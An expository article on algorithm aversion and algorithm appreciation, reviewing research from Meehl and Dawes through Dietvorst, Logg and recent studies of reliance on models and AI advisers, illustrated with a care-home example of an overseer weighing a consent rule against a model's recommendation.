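# Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation: when people follow a rule, a model or their own judgment

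## The overseer's three choices and how reliance is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on an algorithm less than on a person who is no more accurate, especially after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, in which people rely on the same advice more when they believe it came from an algorithm than when they believe it came from a person. The word "algorithm" covers any fixed or learned procedure that turns inputs into an answer, from adding up a few points to a large language model. Psychologists have found both tendencies, mostly in forecasting and estimation tasks where people may give any answer they like. A written prohibition complicates many real decisions.

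Suppose a care home uses an AI assistant to handle requests for residents' records. The home has instructed it in writing never to share a record with anyone not on the resident's consent list. A resident collapses, and an ambulance crew not on the list asks for the record. The assistant includes a model trained on thousands of past requests, which recommends sending the whole record. The duty manager, who has to decide, would share only the list of the resident's medicines.

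The consent instruction is an explicit rule, a written instruction about what must or must not happen in a class of cases. The part trained on past requests is a learned model, whose answers come from patterns in data. The manager is the overseer, the person who makes the final decision after seeing what the rule or the model recommends. Because the rule and the model give different answers, this is a rule-versus-judgment conflict, and the manager can keep to the rule, follow the model or go with intuition. Whichever the manager chooses will override, or depart from, at least one of the two recommendations. The manager may also have private information, meaning facts that the assistant lacks. For example, the resident may have said last week that nobody outside the home should ever see the psychiatric notes.

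### Clinical and statistical prediction

The founding experiments were simpler. They grew out of an argument in clinical psychology that Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota set out in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl wanted to know whether experts or formulas better predict what people will do, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole or an applicant will do well in law school. He called an expert's informal judgment clinical prediction, and a calculation from the outcomes of similar past cases statistical prediction. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl set narrow terms for the comparison. The question must have a short list of possible answers, and the expert and the formula must work from the same machine-readable data. Performance is averaged over many cases, so a brilliant prediction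 about one unusual patient counts no more than a routine one.

On those terms the formulas almost never did worse, and they could be very simple. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each Illinois prisoner up for parole, such as previous work and type of offence, scored each fact 0 or 1, and added up the points. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared the method with two prison psychiatrists. When they judged a man unlikely to violate parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time; when they judged a man likely to violate it, they were right 30% and 51% of the time. With a cutoff at ten points, Burgess's method was right 86% of the time when it predicted no violation and 51% of the time when it predicted one. It also produced a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists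 could answer "uncertain".

Twenty-five years after Meehl's book, Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula does not need good weights. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally pick the weights that best fit past outcomes, but Dawes tried equal weights. He used three facts about psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon (entrance-exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their college) to predict how the faculty would later rate them. The equal-weight formula had a correlation of .48 with those ratings, compared with .19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. Fitted weights had a correlation of .38 under cross-validation, which tests weights on cases that were not used to choose them. None of the three methods predicted very well, and the committee's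 figure is shaky because only 23 of the 111 students could be included in that comparison. But Dawes searched the literature and found no study in which clinical judgment beat statistical prediction when both used the same codable facts.

Dawes's explanation was that people are good at knowing which facts matter but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings had virtually no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the coded features did predict survival. A linear model fitted to an expert's own judgments also often predicts outcomes better than the expert does. This was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who diagnosed neurosis or psychosis from personality-test profiles. The usual explanation is that the model weighs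 the facts as the expert does, but consistently.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht's account of the results, mechanical methods were ahead by at least about five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, the two sides were within about five points in 48%, and clinicians were clearly ahead in less than 6%. The algorithms date from before 2000, and none resembled a modern language model.

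Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost by definition from the way the contest is scored. Take all the prisoners whose recorded facts are identical, and let q be the share of them who go on to violate parole. A method that uses only those facts has to give all of them the same forecast, p. If the penalty is squared error, the average penalty for the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 costs 0.16 per man, a confident forecast of 0 costs 0.20, and a noncommittal 0.5 costs 0.25. So the best possible forecast is a rate, and counting past cases is the natural way to estimate a rate, provided the future resembles the past. Often it doesn't. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades although they lose their value within years.

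Experts object that they notice things the formula leaves out, and Meehl took the objection seriously. In his example, an actuarial table puts the chance that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on a Friday at 90%, but this Friday Glotz has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should disregard the table. Meehl replied that we can still count how often experts are right when they say a case is different. If their record in those cases is worse than the table's, we would do better to ignore them. The duty manager's preference for the drug list might rest on a fact like the broken leg or on a hunch, and the two can feel much the same to the manager.

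### Choosing a forecaster and weighing advice

We can't predict what people will do with an algorithm's answers just from knowing that it is accurate. Experimenters have two standard ways to find out.

One way to measure reliance is to make people choose between two forecasters. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants whether a statistical model's estimates or a person's (usually their own) should determine their bonus on a series of forecasts. The measure was the share who picked the model. This method gives participants a reason to choose carefully, because if the model is better, those who pick the person earn less on average. But the measure is coarse, since someone who thinks the model is slightly worse than a person gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is worthless.

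The other measure is the weight on advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees some advice, and then makes a final estimate. The weight is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, sees advice of 160, and settles on 149. They have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.45. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. If the advice equals the first estimate, the weight can't be calculated, because the formula divides by zero. If someone moves away from the advice, the weight is negative, and researchers typically reset it to zero. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, warn that this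 biases the averages towards finding that people take advice, though they think the problem is usually small.

What weight would be best? Start with an adviser who is exactly as good as the participant. Each estimate is the truth plus an error, the two errors are independent, and both have variance σ². A final estimate that puts weight w on the advice then has an error variance of

(1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²

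which is smallest at w = 0.5, where it is half of what either person has alone. This is why 50% is the usual benchmark. The gain comes from errors that cancel. If the man in the photograph really weighs 152 pounds, the guess of 140 is off by 12 and the advice of 160 is off by 8, but their average is off by only 2. If the two people tend to make the same mistakes, averaging gains less, though the best weight is still one half.

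The benchmark applies only to a single adviser who is as skilled as the participant. If the adviser's typical error is half the participant's, and the errors are still independent, the best weight on the advice is 80%.

Most people stay below 50%. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the typical figure from earlier research at 30–35%. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found a slightly higher average of 39%, though signs of publication bias suggest the true figure is lower. The average was 32% when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. The actual accuracy of the advice had no independent effect, but participants often had only the description to go on.

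People may give their own estimate more weight than an adviser's because they know the reasons for their own and can't see the adviser's. *Seeking advice* (Hütter and Ache, 2016) starts from this idea. Another explanation is overconfidence, since people routinely rate their own judgment above that of their peers. Both explanations apply to human advisers too, so a participant who moves 35% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate may treat advice from anyone the same way.

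An average weight can also misrepresent what individuals did. A mean of 0.45 could come from a group in which everyone moved 45% of the way towards the advice, or one in which 45% of people adopted it outright and the rest ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* and found that people frequently make all-or-nothing choices. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed the data from Logg and colleagues and found the same three clusters (ignore, compromise, adopt).

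### Less than whom?

"People don't trust algorithms" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Algorithm aversion can mean that people trust an algorithm less than they trust another person. A clean test is to give two groups the same advice, telling one that it came from a person and the other that it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues did this and found that people gave the advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm.

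Algorithm aversion can also mean that people trust an algorithm less than they trust themselves. Tests that ask participants to choose between the algorithm and their own estimate measure this, so a low preference for the algorithm may reflect confidence in themselves more than distrust of algorithms. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 88% of participants choosing between a statistical model and another participant preferred to stake their bonus on the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the model.

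Finally, it can mean that people trust an algorithm less than its accuracy warrants. To test this, an experimenter needs to know the right weight for the advice. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one person picked at random from the same 314. The best weights were about 100% for the algorithm and 50% for the person, but participants gave them 34% and 24%. So these participants appreciated the algorithm, by the usual definition, but still gave it far too little weight.

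Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. They also distinguish appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. An overseer who accepts every output of a model that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, without distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. Neither a forced choice nor an average weight on advice would reveal this, so researchers have to look at correct and incorrect advice separately, for instance with hit and false-alarm rates. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and only 22 met their criteria.

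### Forecasting formulas and explicit rules

Dietvorst and colleagues define "algorithm" in a footnote as any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, so the term covers both decision rules and statistical models. In their experiments, participants chose between a statistical model and a person. Because nobody had to choose between a rule and a model, the findings do not by themselves show which of these people prefer.

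Even the "decision rules" in that footnote are tools for forecasting. Burgess's points total, for example, is a simple stated calculation that predicts an outcome, but no one is bound to act on it. A parole board could look at a man's total, agree that he would probably reoffend, and release him anyway without disobeying anyone. The consent rule in the care home is an instruction and makes no prediction. A manager who departs from it has broken the rule, even if the disclosure saves the resident's life. Recht notes a similar difference between statistical prediction and other mechanical procedures, such as applying a fixed threshold to decide who qualifies for a tax credit. The threshold does not forecast what the taxpayer will do.

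Meehl's case for formulas rests entirely on how often their forecasts are right. We could count how often obeying the consent rule leads to harm, but that count would leave out part of the rule's purpose, which is to let residents decide who reads their records. So the finding that formulas predict better than experts is not a reason for the manager to obey the consent rule. And even if people avoid formulas, it doesn't follow that they ignore rules.

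A formula can acquire authority when an institution orders people to follow it. If the Illinois board had ordered that no man with fewer than five points could go free, Burgess's total would have become part of an explicit rule, and a board member who doubted the total in a particular case would have had to ask whether disagreement was allowed. A learned model could acquire the same authority if the care home told its staff to do whatever the model recommends.

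Authority also changes what a compromise means. Giving the ambulance crew only the drug list breaches the consent rule, just as sending the whole record would. Yet on a scale where refusing the crew is 0 and sending the whole record is 1, sharing the list looks like a modest move towards the model, perhaps 0.2.

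## The view that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err

According to this view, people will use an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, and then they abandon it faster than they would abandon a person who made the same mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a drive to work. A driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably go on trusting their own judgment. If a satnav had suggested the detour, many drivers would hesitate to follow its advice next time. Every forecaster makes mistakes eventually, so if the view is right, people who track an algorithm's results will often end up choosing a worse forecaster.

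### The 2015 experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people in a Wharton School laboratory played business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each of a series of real past students, including test scores, work experience and interview quality, and predicted the student's percentile in the class on a mix of grades, classmates' respect and career success. The algorithm was a statistical model that used the same eight facts. Participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built it using data from hundreds of past students.

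The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the student's true percentile after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true percentiles. A third did both, so they could compare their own forecasts with the model's for each student, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Each participant had to use one or the other for all ten students.

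The other studies varied this design. In one, all 206 participants saw both sets of practice forecasts. In another, 354 people chose between the model and a participant from the first study, after seeing whatever practice results that participant had seen. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, instead had participants rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, given five facts such as population rank and number of major airports. They had ten practice rounds, then a single forecast that determined their bonus. An exact answer earned $1, and each rank of error cost 15 cents.

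The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's for the business students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. The model's forecasts correlated .53 with the students' actual results, compared with .16 for people's forecasts. In the first study, the average participant would have earned $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

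How many people chose it? For the largest study, an online teaching page called *Reproducing the original findings* counts the choices from the original data:

| Practice forecasts seen before choosing | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

With the groups combined, 57% of people who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. If seeing the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in a million. Seeing their own mistakes had no clear effect on people's choices.

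The people who saw both sets of forecasts are the most important group for this view, because they could compare the model with the human forecaster. Across the five studies, 741 people were in this group, and 610 of them saw the model make smaller errors on average. Yet the group as a whole was among the least likely to choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues also compared only those who had seen the model do better with people who had not seen it perform. Those who had seen it do better were still clearly less likely to choose it in three of the four studies that allowed this comparison, but in the smaller airline study the difference was too small to rule out chance (p = .11). They ran the larger airline study partly because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results.

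The drop also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, so people's attachment to their own forecasts can't fully explain it. That attachment does seem to matter, since more people bet on the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own, although this compares separate studies.

### Confidence and inflated expectations

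After choosing, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group, 2.49 among those who had seen the model's forecasts, and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. In a statistical analysis, lower confidence in the model explained part of the drop in how many people chose it.

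People who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, but most bet on the human. Most people seem to have treated the human as the default and chosen the model only if they were more confident in it. Participants rated their confidence after choosing, so some may have given ratings that justified their choice.

Another possible explanation for the drop in confidence is that people started out expecting far too much. In the large airline study, participants with no practice thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would get 17. The actual figures were about six and two. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts guessed about 15 for the model. They were right to be less confident, but their guess was still much too high.

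But the bet depended only on whether the model was better than the participant, not on how good it was in absolute terms, and people's beliefs about this were roughly right. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated that the model was off by 6.5 ranks on average and that they themselves were off by 8.3. Even so, 58% of them bet on themselves, which is hard to explain as a sensible correction of inflated hopes.

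No participant in the experiments saw a flawless model, so the results show only the effect of watching an imperfect one perform. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that the model's errors put people off. That inference is reasonable, but testing it directly would require varying the number of errors.

### Why a model's mistakes might count for more

Beliefs about perfection may explain some of people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it perform, but they can't explain all of it. An old explanation is that people know an algorithm will sometimes be wrong but imagine that a person could get everything right. The large airline study counts against this, because every group thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction. Among participants who expected the model to be perfect more often than they would be, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it,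 compared with 55% of those who had. This gap of 8 points is smaller than the 14 points in the full sample.

Perhaps people think that a model, unlike a person, doesn't learn from its mistakes. If so, they would judge the model more harshly for the same error because they expect the model to repeat it. In four of the studies, participants compared the model with the human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better), with 3 meaning no difference. They rated the human better at learning from mistakes, with averages from 3.67 to 3.91, and the averages for getting better with practice were almost the same.

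Participants were right that a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its mistakes, but they overestimated how much people learn from theirs. In the study where everyone practised alongside the model, participants' average error fell only from 29.1 percentiles over the 15 practice forecasts to 28.6 over the paid ones, so they had learned almost nothing from the feedback. The researchers describe these ratings as exploratory, and they did not test whether changing people's beliefs about learning would change their choices.

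Participants also thought humans were better at spotting exceptions, like Meehl's professor with the broken leg, but only when the task was about people. They rated humans better at this on the business-student task (3.55 and 3.91 in the two studies that measured it), and better at finding underrated candidates. On the airline-passenger task they saw no difference (3.02 and 2.98). People turned away from the model in the airline studies too, so the effect doesn't require a belief that humans are better at spotting exceptions. That belief might still strengthen the effect when people judge other people, as in the care home.

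Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a different kind of explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains Because They Have Diminishing Sensitivity* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They argue that the first unit of error bothers people more than the fifth, and the fifth more than the fifteenth, so people will gamble on a forecaster who might be exactly right.

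A small calculation shows how this could lead someone to choose the worse forecaster. Suppose that an error of e ranks feels as bad as √e. A model is always off by 4 ranks. A person is exactly right half the time and off by 9 ranks the other half, so their average error is 4.5. The two forecasters then feel this bad on average:

model: √4 = 2

person: ½ × √0 + ½ × √9 = 1.5

The person feels better despite having the larger average error. Curves other than the square root would give the same result if they flatten quickly enough.

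According to an account from Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In other experiments, the researchers made outcomes harder to predict while the algorithm still used the best possible strategy. As uncertainty increased, more people chose their own predictions, even though many recognised that the algorithm was better on average. Their belief that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect mattered more.

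Participants in the 2015 airline study reported the opposite belief, that the model had the better chance of perfection. A preference for long shots should have pushed them towards the model, so it can't explain why they abandoned it. The mechanism makes more sense where outcomes are noisy and nobody can expect a consistently good forecast. It also doesn't require anyone to see a mistake, because a person who knows that the algorithm can't be perfect might avoid it from the start.

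In *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (2025), Dietvorst extends the idea to predictions in general, proposing that people care more about being right than about keeping their expected error small. People may also make the mistake of judging an algorithm against a performance goal rather than against the alternative. In another study that Chicago Booth describes, participants who learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better.

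### Replications and newer tests

Direct replications are scarce. *Replication report resources*, a teaching page on replication methods, lists one published replication of the large airline study, by Jung and Seiter (2021). It reports that they found an effect similar in size to the original's, a difference of about 14 percentage points. Prahl and Van Swol (2017) compared advice from people with advice from automation and found only part of the expected pattern. Their participants did not use human advice more in general, but after receiving bad advice, they reduced their use of automated advice more than their use of human advice.

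That result fits a narrow reading of the view, in which people don't start out disliking algorithms but turn against them after seeing them err. The control group in the large airline study also fits this reading, since 54% of people who had seen no forecasts chose the model. Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst's task without showing anyone the model's mistakes, and most of their participants also chose the model. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions and were given varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

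Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, found that seeing more errors made people less willing to rely on generative AI. Their 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts, and the researchers varied whether it failed on one, three or five. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where success would earn 50 cents. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

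These participants did not obviously overreact. The experiment drew a random price for each task, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so the best bid was 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. Someone who took the practice record at face value would have bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, compared with 20 under this rule. The comparison is rough, since participants had to write their own prompts in the paid tasks and may have expected less success than in practice. But the low bids look more like general caution than disgust at the errors. The researchers had also expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, but found no significant difference.

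This experiment had no human who made the same errors, so we can't tell from it whether people hold AI to a stricter standard. The fourth experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included a human adviser for comparison. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed some of them with either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. After each conversation they gave a final answer and learned the correct one. The adviser argued for the correct answer in either all four opening conversations or only two. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer.

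GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people when its record was perfect and 55% when half its past advice had been wrong. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. So a poor record reduced the language model's influence far more than the humans', as the 2015 studies would lead us to expect. But the model started from a much higher rate, and participants did not come to prefer human advisers. Even with the poor record, it persuaded people at least as often as humans with the same record did.

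It is also unclear how participants saw their advisers. The instructions said only that they would talk to "an advisor". Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% recognised it as an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to an AI. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers' messages. The difference may therefore come partly from how the two kinds of adviser argued rather than from a stricter standard for machines.

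Jones and colleagues also found that a language model's errors made people harder to persuade only when people learned the correct answers. In their third experiment, the model tried to talk participants out of a correct answer that they had been confident about. When participants had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, the model succeeded 67% of the time after four correct recommendations and 21% of the time after four wrong ones. Without this feedback, it succeeded 38% of the time after four correct recommendations and 48% of the time after four wrong ones, a difference that was not significant.

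Participants in the 2015 experiments got feedback moments after every practice forecast, but people who oversee a model often get none. If the duty manager sends a resident's record because the model recommends it, a wrong disclosure may be discovered only when the resident or a relative complains. The manager might go for months without a reason to distrust the model and then react strongly to a single complaint, though none of these experiments tested such infrequent feedback.

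*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises a field study by Liu and colleagues of ride-hailing drivers who received recommendations about where to go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that clashed with their own experience of a place at that time of day. This resembles a reaction to error, but a clash with experience doesn't show that the algorithm was wrong.

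### Letting people adjust the forecast

The best-known remedy is to give people a little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. The algorithm was again a statistical model, and participants knew from the start that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts. On the airline task, 47% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 75% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to five ranks and 77% of those who could overrule 10 forecasts.

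The amount by which people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose it. In a further study, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. An adjustment of two percentiles can do very little for a forecast that is typically off by 17.5, so people can't have wanted this control mainly for accuracy. Those with the two-percentile limit didn't use all of it, moving the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

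These participants had read about the model's average error but had not seen it make mistakes before choosing. A fourth study, in an early manuscript of the paper (a later version has three studies), examined how people react after seeing it err. The researchers assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them within limits or adjust them freely, and told them their results after ten forecasts. Only the people who had used the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although they had done slightly better than the others. In the next round, 12% of this group chose to rely entirely on the model, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it. So giving people some control over the forecasts seems to reduce the reaction that the 2015 studies found.

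Unlimited control was less useful than limited control. In that next round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used the model alone. People who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own judgment were off by 24.5. Participants picked their own method, so careful forecasters may have favoured some options, but the limit at least prevented the largest mistakes.

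This remedy suits forecasts on a numerical scale, where a small change usually does little harm. It is harder to apply to the care home's consent rule, because the manager must either disclose a record to the ambulance crew or withhold it.

### Showing people their own record

Another approach is to address people's confidence in their own judgment. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) studied hiring decisions with 744 workers and 754 managers. According to the summary in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, much of the managers' reluctance to use an algorithm was due to overconfidence, and giving them feedback on their own hiring performance raised the share who delegated to it from 34% to 50%. Making the algorithm more transparent had little effect.

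The 2015 studies offer weaker support for this remedy. In the large airline study, 60% of people who had seen only their own practice results chose the model, compared with 54% of those who had seen no results, and practice did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves. Perhaps the managers were more overconfident to begin with, or received feedback that was harder to ignore, but the two designs differ in too many ways to tell.

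Still, Dietvorst and colleagues found a sign that self-confidence matters. In the study where everyone saw both sets of forecasts, some participants earned their bonus by coming within 20 percentiles of the truth, which made the task feel easier, while others faced stricter terms. Although the model was the same for everyone, people with the easier target were less likely to choose it. They were as confident in the model as the others were, but more confident in themselves (3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67).

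Payment can also increase reliance on algorithms. The special-issue summary reports that Greiner and colleagues found people relied more on algorithmic advice about Airbnb prices when pay depended on performance. Bockstedt and Buckman found that people became more open to AI help when the experimenters described poor performance as a loss rather than good performance as a gain.

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 measured effects from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Changing the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. The most promising methods included telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither method makes the algorithm more accurate,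 so an organisation that uses them needs to check first that its algorithm performs better than the people it advises.

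## The view that people give algorithms more weight than they give other people

Logg and colleagues argue that because people discount advice from almost anyone, testing whether they distrust algorithms requires comparing an algorithm with another adviser. When they made that comparison, people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake gave its advice more weight than they gave other people's. Logg and colleagues don't dispute what Dietvorst and colleagues found about people who watch a model err, but they object to other researchers citing that work as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general.

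They cite older evidence consistent with their view. In experiments from the late 1990s, Dijkstra and colleagues showed people arguments about logic problems. People agreed more with the same argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than when they thought it came from a person, and this preference persisted after they saw the system err.

### The same advice under two labels

In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, everyone received the same number as advice and only the description of its source changed, so any difference in the weight people gave it had to come from what they assumed about the source.

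The researchers also wanted to describe the advice truthfully, whether they attributed it to people or to an algorithm. They used the average of earlier participants' guesses, because the guesses came from people and averaging is a very simple algorithm.

In the first experiment, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the man weighed 164 pounds. In the second, participants forecast where ten songs would place on the Billboard Hot 100 that week. In the third, they read a description of someone called Mike or Julia, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Mike or Julia would find that person and how much they would enjoy dinner together. This was the most subjective task the researchers could think of. A further experiment used the weight-guessing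 task again but described the human adviser as a single person.

| Task | Participants | Human source on the label | Weight on algorithm's advice | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Man's weight again | 102 | Another participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

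The gap was similar for all the tasks, including the matchmaking. In the first experiment, participants' confidence in their estimates also rose by about 9 points on a 100-point scale after advice from the algorithm, compared with 4 or 5 after advice from people. Older participants gave the algorithm as much weight as younger ones did, and people who were better with numbers gave it somewhat more.

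Each of these participants saw only one adviser, so they might have preferred the person if they could have compared the two. In the last experiment in the table, another 52 people could choose which adviser to hear from, and 39 of them (75%) picked the algorithm.

Specialists did not expect this result. The researchers showed the materials from the matchmaking experiment to 119 academics, recruited mainly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered them a better chance at a $100 bonus for more accurate predictions. On average, the academics predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but the participants had given human advice 0.12 less. Senior researchers predicted no more accurately than graduate students.

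Other studies have found a similar preference. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that people gave an algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than a crowd's, and that the gap widened as problems became harder. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, people changed their answers 31% of the time after advice from an algorithm and 18% of the time after advice from other people. But in a 2022 experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, replotted in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people moved towards identical advice by similar amounts whether it was labelled as human or AI.

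### When the alternative is one's own judgment

Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened in two situations. The first was when people chose between the algorithm and themselves. In one experiment, 88% of participants picked a statistical model over another participant, but only 66% picked it over themselves. The experiment had 403 participants and used the airline-passenger task from Dietvorst and colleagues, with a bonus of up to $1.

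The confidence ratings help to explain the drop. People were about equally confident in the model in both cases, but they were more confident in their own estimate (2.86 on a five-point scale) than in another participant's (2.53).

Two-thirds is still a clear majority, but it may not be stable. In the large airline study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 54% of people with no practice chose the model over their own judgment on the same task. Participants in both experiments also chose before they had worked out their own answer. The duty manager in the care home already has an opinion when the model's recommendation arrives, and may find that opinion harder to give up.

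### Professionals who discount advice

The preference for algorithms also disappeared among experienced forecasters. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, and 301 members of the public from an online work site. Both groups guessed the weight of the man in the photograph and then estimated the chances of three events:

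- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016.
- A North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016.
- The United Kingdom would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017.

The advice on these events came from an online forecasting tournament, and participants read that it was either the forecasters' average or an algorithm's estimate.

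The public again gave the algorithm more weight, while the professionals gave little weight to either source. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* reports that the professionals gave the algorithm's advice a weight of between 0.15 and 0.30, even on questions outside their field, such as the one about Tesla. The two groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labeled as human, but the public forecast better when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring good advice made the professionals less accurate.

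The professionals clearly discounted the advice, but how much accuracy they lost by doing so is less certain. The estimate rests on three events, which the researchers scored with the Brier score. This adds the squared error on the chance that the event happens to the squared error on the chance that it doesn't, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of passing 80,000, and Tesla fell short, so the score was 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The advice on Brexit was 54% and scored 0.42. The advice on sanctions was 12%, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline, so the score was 1.55. The average over the three is 0.68, while someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.50. With another set of events, ignoring the advice might have reduced the professionals' accuracy more, or not at all.

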